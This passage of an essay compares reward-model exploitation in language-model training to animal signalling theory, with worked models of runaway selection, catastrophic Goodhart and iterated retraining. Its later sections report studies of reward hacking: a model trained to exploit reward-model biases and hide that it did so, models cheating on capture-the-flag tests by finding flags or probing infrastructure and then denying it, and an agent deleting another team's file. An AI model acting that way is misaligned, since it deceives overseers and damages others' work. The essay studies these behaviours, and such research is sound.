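| Sensitivity | On the signal and on sensitivity | Stays exaggerated | Remain partly sensitive |

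Females end up substantially worse off mainly when they need their sensitivity for something else, such as finding food. Selection outside mating then keeps them responsive, and males exploit the response. When that selection is weak, females can become almost indifferent with little loss of fitness. Rowe and colleagues concluded that arms races should be less common than Gavrilets's model had implied.

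Their conclusion depends partly on how they set up the model. A completely indifferent female still mates in half of her encounters, because the formula gives 50% whenever S is zero. If females never mated without stimulation, indifference would be a poor escape. Biologists also can't easily check which path a species took. If females have become indifferent without losing much fitness, there may be no harm left to measure, even if conflict drove the process.

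A reward model can also become indifferent to a feature. If the feature is worthless, such as triple spaces between words, developers lose nothing by removing its effect on the score. Length is harder, because a reward model that ignored everything associated with length would judge some answers less accurately. By analogy with Rowe and colleagues' last case, exploitation should last longest for features that carry some information about quality.

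Female indifference to one signal may not end the arms race either. Rowe and colleagues suggest that males may then succeed with a different trait, so that each signal moves towards an equilibrium but another replaces it before it gets there.

### Fisher's runaway

Fisher's runaway process, in which offspring inherit genes for an ornament together with genes for preferring it, can exaggerate the ornament even if females and males have no conflict over mating. Russell Lande turned the idea into equations in 1981. Let z be the average size of the ornament, θ the size that is best for survival, and y the average strength of the preference. The net selection on the ornament is

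u = k × y − n × (z − θ)

where k is the strength of sexual selection and n the strength of natural selection. In each generation z changes by G(m) × u and y by G(mf) × u, where G(m) is the genetic variance of the ornament and G(mf) its genetic covariance with the preference. When u is zero, both stop changing. That happens along a whole line of combinations, in which stronger preferences go with larger ornaments.

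To see whether a population near the line returns to it, put the two changes into the formula for u. The new value is

u × [1 + k × G(mf) − n × G(m)]

According to *Runaway evolution from male‐male competition*, the population in Lande's model runs away from the line if k × G(mf) is greater than n × G(m). For example, let k = 0.5, n = 0.2 and G(m) = 1. If G(mf) is 0.3, u shrinks by 5% per generation and the population settles. If G(mf) is 0.5, u grows by 5% per generation and is about 130 times as large after 100 generations.

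These equations assume that preferences don't reduce fitness. In simulations reported in *Evolution of female multiple mating*, preferences that did reduce fitness fell back to the low level at which selection against them balanced new mutations. The males' display gradually declined too, so a runaway can start and then reverse.

*The evolution of mating preferences for genetic attractiveness and quality* (Henshaw, Fromhage and Jones, 2022) models mate choice when searching for a mate lowers a female's fitness but having a preference does not. It simulates up to 15 ornaments at once over a million generations. Each ornament either depended on the male's quality or was arbitrary. When all the ornaments were arbitrary, females largely stopped searching once the parameter for this loss of fitness rose above 0.0001. When the ornaments depended on quality, females kept searching at values a hundred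 times as high. When both kinds evolved together, females that were already searching for high-quality males could also choose by arbitrary ornaments, so these became exaggerated too.

Receiver bias affected the outcome in two ways. Strong preferences for ornaments that no male yet had arose by chance, like the hidden preferences of small neural networks, and sometimes started the exaggeration of a new ornament. Ornaments that stood out more to the females' senses also became exaggerated more often. A bias can therefore influence which ornament evolves even if Fisher's process causes much of the later exaggeration.

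### What can keep a signal honest

Index signals are hard to fake because they depend physically on the quality they indicate. The height of a scent mark looks like an index of body size, because a small animal cannot reach as high. But McCoy and Haig report that undersized male dwarf mongooses mark higher than expected for their size, and that dwarf mongooses often do handstands to mark. Once every male does a handstand, height may indicate size again.

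Trade-offs can also keep a signal honest. Suppose that a signal of size x brings a male a benefit of 2x and a harm of h × x², where h is 0.1 for a healthy male and 0.2 for a sick one. The best size is 1/h, which is 10 for the healthy male and 5 for the sick one, so females can tell them apart. The sick male gains 5 overall from a signal of size 5, but he would gain nothing from one of size 10, because the benefit and the harm would both be 20. If h were the same for both males, they would produce the same signal and females could not use it to tell them apart.

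Biologists have long disagreed about what such examples show. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle, which holds that a signal is reliable because it is wasteful. For example, a peacock that survives with an enormous tail must be strong. Many biologists doubted this until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in which such signals were honest at equilibrium. Biologists widely took the model as vindicating Zahavi.

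Dustin Penn and Szabolcs Számadó argued in 2020 that this was a mistake, and called the handicap principle an erroneous hypothesis. In their view, Grafen's model depends on trade-offs that differ between good and poor signallers, and waste does not make a signal honest. An honest signaller may lose very little by signalling, as long as a dishonest one would lose by cheating. For example, a badge of dominance could be honest even if growing it did not reduce a male's fitness, provided that rivals attacked weak males that wore it.

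The worked example supports Penn and Számadó. The healthy male's signal has a cost of 10, but it is honest because h differs between the males. If a given signal had the same high cost for both, it would be wasteful and carry no information. John and colleagues add that conclusions in this dispute often depend on which parts of the system people assume to be at equilibrium. The example also treats h as fixed, but a male that finds a less costly way to look red lowers his h, and the signal may then stop being honest.

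Even with fixed costs, the contest may never settle. van Doorn and Weissing (2006), in *Sexual Conflict and the Evolution of Female Preferences*, let three things evolve: female preference, the ornaments of good males and the ornaments of poor males. In their main example, a good male got somewhat more attractiveness than a poor one from the same investment. Under some conditions, the population went through a cycle:

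1. Poor males invest little in the ornament, so it is a good guide to quality and females evolve a preference for it.
2. Good males quickly evolve larger ornaments. Poor males follow slowly, partly because they are rare and selection seldom acts on genes that matter only in them.
3. As poor males catch up, females evolve still stronger preferences in order to tell the two apart.
4. Being choosy eventually costs females more than it gains them. The preference collapses, and the ornaments shrink.

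The cycle then repeats in the opposite direction, with a preference for ornaments smaller than the size best for survival. Whether the population cycled at all depended on small genetic details. It settled when good and poor males shared 40% of the genes for investment in the ornament, but cycled when they shared 30%. Cycles were more likely when males evolved slowly compared with females and when the ornament was a poor indicator to begin with.

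The model also produced elaboration when van Doorn and Weissing added a second, inferior ornament to a population that had settled. Females were expected to ignore the new ornament at equilibrium, but it set off a cycle that preserved the preferences for both ornaments. In a larger version, as many as 20 ornaments evolved together, although males differed in only two aspects of quality. The proxy treadmill is therefore possible in a population with explicit costs, but not inevitable.

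### What exploitation costs a policy

An exaggerated signal can starve an animal or attract predators, but a policy faces no such danger when it pads an answer. The closest equivalent in training is the KL penalty, which applies to improvements and exploits alike, as if h were the same for healthy and sick males. The penalty can limit exaggeration, but it doesn't make a high score a reliable sign of a good answer.

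A check that bad answers usually fail is closer to what keeps animal signals honest. One such check is the program that supplied correct examples for Hong and colleagues' mathematics training, because padding or a confident tone can't make a wrong final answer right.

The penalty may not even limit exaggeration. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) wrote the reward model's score as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. They asked how much score a policy can gain from errors alone while staying close to the starting model. This depends on how quickly large errors become rare. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

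In two invented cases, the probability of an error above x is 1/x² (heavy-tailed) or exp(−x) (light-tailed). The policy makes answers with very large errors slightly more common without changing the relative frequencies of the others.

| Tail | Answers made more common | Their new share | Gain in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | Errors above 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 20 | 0.08 |
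| Heavy | Errors above 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 0.00015 |
| Light | Errors above 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 9.9 |
| Light | Errors above 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 10 |

With a heavy tail, the policy can get the same 20 points with less and less divergence by choosing rarer and more extreme errors. Kwa and colleagues proved that, in general, it can raise its score by any amount at any divergence above zero while its true reward stays no better than the starting model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. With a light tail, the largest possible gain in score at any given divergence is finite, and it shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

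Kwa and colleagues also proved that if V and X are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and V has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the best policy's true reward grow without limit. They acknowledge, however, that the independence assumption seems to fail in practice. For instance, an invented detail makes an answer worse but can raise its score, because the reward model treats it as a sign of quality. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true reward fell under strong optimisation, so this result evidently did not apply to them.

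Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two public reward models. The scores of one, Starling 7B-alpha, were roughly normally distributed over 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. They also used a search algorithm to find token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best of these scored only about 2 points above the chat model's average, and the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02 points, despite a large KL divergence from the chat model of 13.35.

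This is good evidence that catastrophic Goodhart was not a danger for Starling, but weak evidence about reward models in general. A reward model's scores can in principle have light tails even if its errors have heavy tails, though Kwa and colleagues think this is unlikely. Their theorem shows only that bad policies with high scores exist, and training may not find them. Developers can rule out catastrophic Goodhart by capping the reward, but ordinary exploitation can still occur because it doesn't require a heavy tail.

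### A small model of repeated correction

A KL penalty may be more useful when developers also retrain the reward model. Suppose that a policy uses a worthless feature, such as padding, by an amount t, and that the reward model gives the feature a weight b. Both should be zero. A negative t means that answers have become too short, and a negative b that the reward model penalises length too much. In each round both change at once, to

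t′ = (1 − λ)t + ab

b′ = (1 − λ)b − ct + s

The constant a sets how strongly the policy responds to the reward, and c sets how strongly retraining corrects overuse. Each value shrinks by a fraction λ every round, which represents the KL penalty's pull towards the starting model for the policy and regularisation (training pressure towards small weights) for the reward model. The constant s is any bias that raters put back each round.

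In this example, a and c are both 0.3, the reward model starts out biased (b = 1), and the policy starts out unbiased (t = 0). The table shows how the policy's use of the feature changes.

| Round | λ = 0, s = 0 | λ = 0.1, s = 0 | λ = 0.1, s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.23 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 16 | −1.99 | −0.39 | −0.25 |
| 27 | 3.20 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 100 | −56.9 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

Without fading, the policy and the reward model overshoot by more each time. By round 5 retraining has brought b almost to zero, but the policy still pads heavily, so the next corrections push b below zero. The policy then shortens its answers too much, and b rises again. With λ at 0.1, the swings die out.

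The squared distance from the state where t and b are both zero, t² + b², shows why. When a = c and s = 0, the cross terms cancel and each round multiplies this quantity by (1 − λ)² + ac. This factor is 1.09 when λ is 0, so the distance grows by about 4% per round. When λ is 0.1, the factor is 0.90 and the distance shrinks by about 5% per round. The system settles if λ is above about 0.046.

With s at 0.05 it settles in the wrong place. At rest λt = ab and λb = s − ct, which together give

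t = as / (λ² + ac) = 0.015 / 0.10 = 0.15

and b = 0.05. Nothing changes any more, but the policy still pads its answers and the reward model still slightly rewards padding. Retraining removes some of the bias in each round and the raters put the same amount back. Developers who waited for the numbers to stop moving would wrongly conclude that they had solved the problem.

They could correct harder. Doubling c to 0.6 cuts the remaining padding from 0.15 to about 0.08, but the swings then shrink by only 0.5% per round, and at c = 0.7 they grow. Stronger correction reduces exploitation at the resting point but can prevent the system from reaching it.

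The model produces a true runaway if retraining reinforces overuse instead of correcting it. When −ct is changed to +ct, with λ at 0.1 and s at 0, t and b grow by 20% per round without reversing if they start out equal. This could happen if a reward model learned from its own high scores for the policy's latest answers. As in Fisher's process, preference and trait strengthen each other, although no genes are involved.

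Real features have limits, so no policy can make its answers 57 units too short. A growing spiral would eventually reach such a limit or turn into a regular cycle. The shift from older reward models that favoured long answers to newer ones that penalise them looks like half an oscillation, which could occur in a system that is settling or in one that is cycling. The four rounds of Wolf and colleagues' experiment are too few to show which is happening.

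### When retraining provably settles

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied models whose predictions change the data they later learn from. For example, a bank that predicts a default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A reward model is in the same position under iterated RLHF, because its scores shape the policy that writes the next answers that judges compare.

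A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it has caused returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches such a point under three conditions:

- The loss (the measure of error that training minimises) is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least some amount γ everywhere and has a single minimum.
- The loss is smooth, so its slope changes by at most L for each unit of change in the model or the data.
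- The data are not too sensitive to the model. If the model's parameters move by a distance d, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε × d, and ε is less than γ/L.

Each round then multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εL/γ. If γ is 1, L is 4 and ε is 0.2, the distance shrinks by at least a fifth per round. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that the guarantee no longer holds if any of the conditions fails. Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining can then fail to settle.

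Reward models are unlikely to meet these conditions. The loss of a large neural network is not convex in its parameters. The policy can also be very sensitive to the reward. With a weak KL penalty, one extra point of score may multiply an answer's odds by thousands. A stronger penalty makes the policy less sensitive, so it may help retraining settle.

Later work has relaxed some of the conditions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) treats the data as depending on a model's predictions instead of its parameters, so the loss no longer has to be convex in the parameters. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024), Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami proved that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. That fits Wolf and colleagues' finding that pooling comparisons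 from all rounds worked best, though their experiment did not test the theorem.

Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always produces the same data, no matter when developers deploy it. Iterated RLHF roughly satisfies this if each new policy starts from the original language model. If each new policy starts from the latest one instead, its answers depend on all earlier training as well as on the current reward model. This may be one reason restarting was more reliable in Wolf and colleagues' experiment.

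A stable model need not be the best one. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose a forecaster sees a clue, +1 or −1, and predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θ × clue. The true probability is 0.5 + (0.2 + 0.25θ) × clue. Retraining replaces θ with 0.2 + 0.25θ, so if θ starts at 0, it goes to 0.2, then 0.25, and settles at about 0.27. The average squared error there is 0.179, but it would be 0.170 at θ = 0.4, because forecasts further from 0.5 make the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

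If the loss is strongly convex and neither it nor the data change too abruptly, the stable point lies close to the best point, meaning the one with the lowest prediction error. However, a reward model could lower its error by pushing the policy towards answers whose ratings are easy to predict, and those answers are not necessarily good.

How fast each side updates also matters. In 2021 Tijana Zrnic and colleagues studied classifiers that judge people who adjust their behaviour in response, as loan applicants might. If one side updates much more slowly than the other, it in effect moves first and can allow for the other's reaction. Zrnic and colleagues showed that learning can settle whichever side is slower, if the speeds differ enough and both sides use suitable learning methods. In some standard problems, both sides did better when the people moved first, with the classifier updating faster.

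In ordinary RLHF the reward model moves first, because developers hold it fixed while the policy trains. Updating both models at every step brings their speeds closer together, which makes these results less reassuring. A difference in speed doesn't always prevent cycles either, since in van Doorn and Weissing's model cycles arose because males evolved too slowly.

The small model is mathematically most similar to a simplified model of generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to produce images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. In 2018 Lars Mescheder and colleagues reduced each network to one number. When both networks updated at the same time, the numbers spiralled away from the solution however small the steps were, just as t and b do at λ = 0. When the networks took turns with small enough steps, the numbers circled the solution without getting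 closer to it or further away.

The small model behaves the same way. If the reward model responds to the policy's new value of t instead of the old one, the swings at λ = 0 neither grow nor die out in the long run. With a and c at 0.3, any λ between 0 and 1 makes them shrink. Iterated RLHF alternates updates in this way, so it should need less damping than simultaneous updating.

Mescheder and colleagues also proved that penalising how steeply the discriminator's output changes around real images makes training settle, provided that training starts close enough to the solution and takes small enough steps. Their proof also assumes that the generator can reproduce the real data exactly, and that the discriminator then has nothing left to detect. The equivalent of that last assumption fails for a reward model trained on biased raters, because the raters go on preferring padding however good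 the answers become.

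## Where does the comparison break down?

Models of arms races assume that receivers change when a signal harms them. Natural selection changes animal receivers in this way, but nothing comparable acts on a reward model. Several other differences each weaken a particular prediction, although a defender of the comparison can answer some of these objections.

### A reward model has no fitness

Selection can make female splitfins less inclined to chase tails even if nobody notices that the habit harms them. Suppose that 1% of a large population carries a gene for ignoring tails, and that the gene raises fitness by 1%, an advantage few field studies could detect. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by 1% per generation, so half the population will carry the gene after about 460 generations.

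A reward model changes only if developers notice the harm, trace it to its source and decide to act. Suppose exploitation makes a new policy slightly worse, so that it wins 49% of comparisons against the old one. Developers would need about 20,000 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with an ordinary significance test. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help if the judges had the same bias as the reward model.

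In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth considers the safeguard of optimising a proxy until things start getting worse, then stopping to look for a better one. This works only if somebody can tell that things are getting worse. Neth points out that the harm may affect something nobody can measure, appear late, or have a cause other than the optimisation.

Counter-adaptation in animals should depend on how much a signal harms receivers, but in training it probably depends more on how visible the harm is. Goblins are easy to spot, whereas an invented detail can go unnoticed because it makes an answer more convincing.

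A defender of the comparison can treat the developers and the reward model together as the receiver. Companies whose models give bad answers lose customers, and John and colleagues describe a similar limit, in which a company that chases its internal targets and stays unprofitable for too long goes bankrupt. But this selection is slow, and it favours whatever customers will pay for, so it may even protect the reward model's bias towards flattery if customers enjoy being flattered.

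### The reward model stays frozen

In ordinary training, the reward model stays fixed while the policy takes many steps. *The determinants of proxy treadmilling in evolutionary models of reliable signals* (Harris, 2024) offers a way to classify this case by comparing how fast three things change: the receiver's preference for a signal, the sender's investment in it, and the signal's marginal cost, which is the cost of making it slightly larger.

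If preferences change much faster than signals, receivers can abandon a signal once it becomes inflated. If preferences change more slowly, inflated signals last longer and the proxy treadmill slows down. If a signal's marginal cost falls faster than investment in it rises, cost no longer restrains it, and even a costly signal will inflate.

A frozen reward model's preferences don't change, so Harris's scheme implies lasting inflation without continual escalation. A policy also loses very little by padding its answers. The models of escalation and cycling can therefore apply only across rounds of retraining, not within a single training run, and developers go through far fewer rounds than animals do generations.

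A frozen reward model is like the females that met the first yellow-tailed splitfin, before they had time to adapt. This is a good defense of the comparison where it concerns exploitation, but it doesn't help where the comparison concerns counter-adaptation.

### Policy and reward model often share an ancestor

Developers often build the policy and the reward model from the same pretrained network, whereas a cuckoo and a magpie belong to separate species. Males and females of one species seem a closer match, since they share most of their genes, but in Fisher's runaway process mating renews the link between ornament and preference in every generation. The policy and the reward model train separately after pretraining. What the policy learns affects the reward model only if the reward model trains on the policy's answers or developers build the next reward model from the latest policy.

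Shared ancestry could still affect the drift. Christian and colleagues found that most reward models scored common words higher than rare ones. Suppose that a reward model adds κ × log π₀(y) to its score, so that it favours whatever the starting policy was already likely to write. The exact solution to KL-penalised training then gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y)^(1 + κ/β) × exp(q(y)/β)

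where q is the rest of the score. Take two equally good answers, one of which the starting policy writes 60% of the time and the other 40%. With κ and β both at 0.1, training raises the first answer's share to 69%. With β at 0.02, it rises to 92%.

Training in this example amplifies a habit the policy already had, and the reward model's bias comes from the same pretraining as the habit. That weakens the prediction that a bias comes first and a new trait then evolves to fit it. A defender of the comparison can reply that the reward model still amplifies the habit. Training copies of one policy against reward models from different families, as suggested earlier, would test this reply.

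### Gradient training is not mutation and selection

Mutations arise whether or not they help, and selection then keeps or discards them. Gradient training calculates how to adjust all of a network's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. It can therefore make many useful changes at once, without every intermediate stage having to survive and breed.

John and colleagues answer this with the psychologist B. F. Skinner's idea of "selection by consequences", that the results of an action determine whether an animal repeats it, much as the results of a trait determine whether it spreads. When one commentator, Bartlett, objected to equating the two processes, John and colleagues replied that they were claiming only a functional equivalence, which is enough to explain why proxies fail in both.

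For policy training, this equivalence is exact in the ideal case. In the simplest model of selection, a type's share of the next generation is its present share multiplied by its fitness and divided by the average fitness. If each answer's fitness is exp(r/β), where r is its reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty, one generation of very strong selection produces the same mix of answers as ideal KL-penalised training.

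Real training departs from the ideal because all of a policy's answers depend on the same parameters, so rewarding one kind of answer changes others. The goblins, for example, spread beyond the Nerdy personality. Genes can also affect several traits at once, but knowing how a fish's genes do this doesn't help predict which behaviours will change together in a language model. An adversary that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, for instance, also became more sycophantic. The comparison may help to predict which trait a reward model will favour, but not what else will change with it.

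### A language model can know about the biases

A male splitfin doesn't know that females eat larvae, but a language model may have learned about reward models and their biases from its training text, and it could use that knowledge.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit reward model biases and hide that it was doing so, then asked four teams of people to investigate it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on an openly available model, Llama 3.3 70B. It had three stages:

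1. The model learned from synthetic documents describing 52 biases. One was that reward models score recipes higher if they contain chocolate, however unsuitable.
2. It learned to prefer answers that exploited these biases. For this stage the researchers held out five biases, removing every example they could find in which one of the five appeared or could have appeared.
3. It learned to conceal what it was doing.

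They then tested five trained biases and the five held-out ones with 100 prompts each. The second stage had made the model exploit both groups more often, and the third stage did not reduce this.

In the replication, the reward was another language model's count of how many of the listed biases each answer used, not the output of an actual reward model. Training did not reward the held-out traits, except in any examples the filter missed. The trained model had read that these traits would score well, and it had learned to act on such information.

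This weakens the central prediction that a policy will drift towards its reward model's actual biases. A policy that had read a false report of a bias towards chocolate might start adding it to soup, even though its reward model had no such bias. Further training would probably correct the mistake, but until then a researcher who looked for the bias in the reward model would not find it.

The evidence is mixed, however. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model only to imitate high-scoring answers, without contrasting them with low-scoring ones, it exploited the trained biases more but the held-out ones less. They suspect that the filter missed some examples where a held-out bias could have appeared but didn't, and that these examples taught the model to leave it out.

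Another experiment tested whether the Llama model would use a bias it had only just read about. The model was given news articles, one of which attributed a new preference either to reward models or to someone else, such as a mathematician. It followed the preference only slightly more often when the article attributed it to reward models, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. In the original experiment, which used Anthropic's Claude Haiku, this difference grew by 11 percentage points over training.

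Concealment worked well. Before the third stage, an automated interrogator often got the model to admit what it was doing. Afterwards the interrogator almost never succeeded, even when it had the list of biases. Marks and colleagues had found two ways around concealment. Asking the model to write the user's side of a conversation revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and asking it to complete a text about "the assistant" did so in 11.4%. Both methods failed almost completely on the Llama model.

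Examining the model's internal activity was more promising. One feature became active when the model exploited several quite different biases and when it read the documents describing them. But the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical subjects, so its activity alone wouldn't prove exploitation.

A defender of the comparison can reply that the researchers gave the policy knowledge about its reward model and then rewarded it for using that knowledge, and that ordinary training may not do either as thoroughly. Accurate knowledge would also tend to speed up the predicted drift rather than redirect it. This reply is reasonable as long as what the policy has read about its reward model is true.

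In a commentary on John and colleagues, Mihnea Moldoveanu argues that agents can usually outwit regulators, because regulators employ them for skills the regulators lack. A regulator who fixes one weakness at a time will therefore tend to lose. John and colleagues reply that proxies also fail when agents are entirely passive, as in many ecological cases. Both are probably right, but about different policies. The comparison with animals describes a policy that finds a bias by chance, while Moldoveanu's account fits one that has information about the bias.

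Another commentator, Haig, suggests that people may strive harder for excellence when they don't know how others will judge their work. This poses a problem for researchers who publish lists of reward model biases. The lists help developers correct the biases, but they may also end up in the next language model's training data, and the model could learn from them how its outputs will be judged.

### Cheating on tests and checkers

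Much recent training for mathematics, programming and agent tasks rewards a policy for passing a test or reaching a result that a program can check. Policies also learn to get this reward without doing the task properly, but whether that counts as exploiting a receiver bias depends on how they do it.

A weak test is the closest case to receiver bias in animals. Suppose a test checks a sorting program on three lists, and the policy writes code that prints the sorted versions of those lists without doing any sorting. The test accepts outputs that normally come from working code, much as a female splitfin responds to a yellow shape that normally comes from a larva.

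The comparison with receiver bias breaks down when an agent steals the answer. If the agent finds the solution in a file it should not have opened, the solution is still correct, so the checker does not overrate it, and the fault lies in how the agent got it. The comparison also breaks down when an agent tampers with the scoring program, which resembles coercion more than signalling.

Models often pass tests by finding the answers instead of solving the tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks that ask for a secret string called a flag. The models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so they passed without cheating 26.1% of the time. The cheating included searching the internet for published solutions and reading files that contained the flags.

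The comparison has a limit in capture-the-flag tasks, where the checker gives a stolen flag the same score as an honestly won one because they are the same string. Comparing the scores of altered answers reveals biases in reward models, but it would find none in this checker, even if models were routinely exploiting it.

Kouremetis also told the models not to cheat. The strictest instructions listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and four cheated more with instructions than without them. Cheating also shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure.

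Tomer Ullman and Sophie Bridgers anticipated some of this in their commentary on John and colleagues. They compare certain proxy failures to a child who is told to put the tablet down, puts it on a table and keeps watching. They argue that adding caveats won't stop someone determined to misunderstand, because each caveat offers another loophole. The shift to probing infrastructure fits their argument, but the large fall in cheating suggests that many models did not behave like someone determined to misunderstand. John and colleagues doubt that cases like the child's belong in their theory, which concerns proxies that amount to a single number.

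Cheating is widespread but varies greatly between models. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating on cybersecurity tasks in all five models it tested, and that most would not admit it when asked. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

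Such a wide range suggests that frequent cheating is not an inevitable result of current training methods. We can't tell from it how much of the cheating resembles receiver bias, because Gray Swan's count combines tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. Faisal describes one case in which an agent, asked to free up space in a shared store, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The agent did free the space, so the problem came from what the request left out. We also can't tell which rewards taught the behaviour, because these tests examine finished models.

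In all these cases, the score rises without a gain in what developers want, which is just Goodhart's law. The comparison with animals adds something to that for learned reward models and weak tests, but very little for stolen answers or tampering.

### Objections to the general theory

The comparison partly rests on a general account of proxy failure that some critics dispute. Peter Nonacs argues that runaway sexual selection is not a failure, because a peahen that picks a showy mate gets attractive sons and more grandchildren. Tuomas Pernu extends the point beyond sexual selection, arguing that addiction is a failure for the person but a success for the brain's dopamine system.

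John and colleagues accept much of this. They reply that no goal is the correct one, and that proxy failure exists only relative to a choice of regulator, goal and agent. They imagine a second island where a predator catches any peacock with an unusually large tail. That population would waste less energy on tails and have higher average fitness. A large tail can therefore be a failure for the population even when it is a success for the individual.

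This reply makes the theory hard to test if an analyst may choose the goal afterwards, because almost any signal then counts as a failure on some description. The objection applies less to reward models if developers say what they want before training starts. Users' ratings made GPT-4o's flattery look like a success, but it failed the standard OpenAI applied later.

In their reply, John and colleagues also distinguish open proxy failure, where the proxy was poor to begin with, from closed proxy failure, where optimising the proxy makes it worse. They consider the difference important because relying more heavily on the proxy may help in the first case but tends to do harm in the second.

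Receiver bias involves both open and closed failures. A reward model that gives higher scores to invented details is a poor proxy before any policy trains against it (an open failure), but the bias does little damage until training makes invented details common (a closed failure). Measuring the bias before training therefore means using the open failure to predict the closed one.

Neth adopts the term "proxy failure" and asks when optimising a proxy does harm, starting from a 2020 model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. In that model, the proxy covers only some of the features that matter, and all the features compete for limited resources. Maximising the proxy then drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value.

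One of Neth's examples shows what follows, with the features renamed here to suit a language model. Suppose that an answer's quality is its clarity x plus its accuracy y, that neither can fall below zero, and that limited space requires

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The reward model scores only clarity. Full optimisation leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a quality of 4.25. This is lower than the starting quality of 6 if both features began at 3, but slightly higher than the starting quality of 4 if both began at 2.

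Harm is therefore not automatic. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a mathematical condition for harm. Neth rejects it because it excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get. The condition also doesn't guarantee harm in the cases it includes. Neth's own condition, Actual Balance, requires that some omitted feature is now above its minimum, and that every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. The policy that starts at 3 and 3 meets this condition, but the one that starts at 2 and 2 does not.

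In theory, changing the proxy during optimisation can avoid the loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved this for a proxy that always tracks the features that matter most and least at that moment, while the other features stay constant. Neth objects that anyone who could measure all this would have little need for a proxy.

Omission, where the reward model ignores something that matters, is a rival explanation for some of what looks like receiver bias. For example, a reward model can value clarity correctly and overrate nothing, yet quality can still fall because accuracy doesn't count towards the reward. Receiver bias predicts that overrated traits will spread, whereas Neth's model predicts that whatever the reward model ignores will decline. Neth's result applies to the long run and doesn't specify how quickly the decline happens, so a KL penalty may stop training before it matters. To tell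 the two explanations apart, researchers could remove a reward model's known biases and train a policy against it. If true reward still fell and no overrated trait had spread, omission would be the better explanation.
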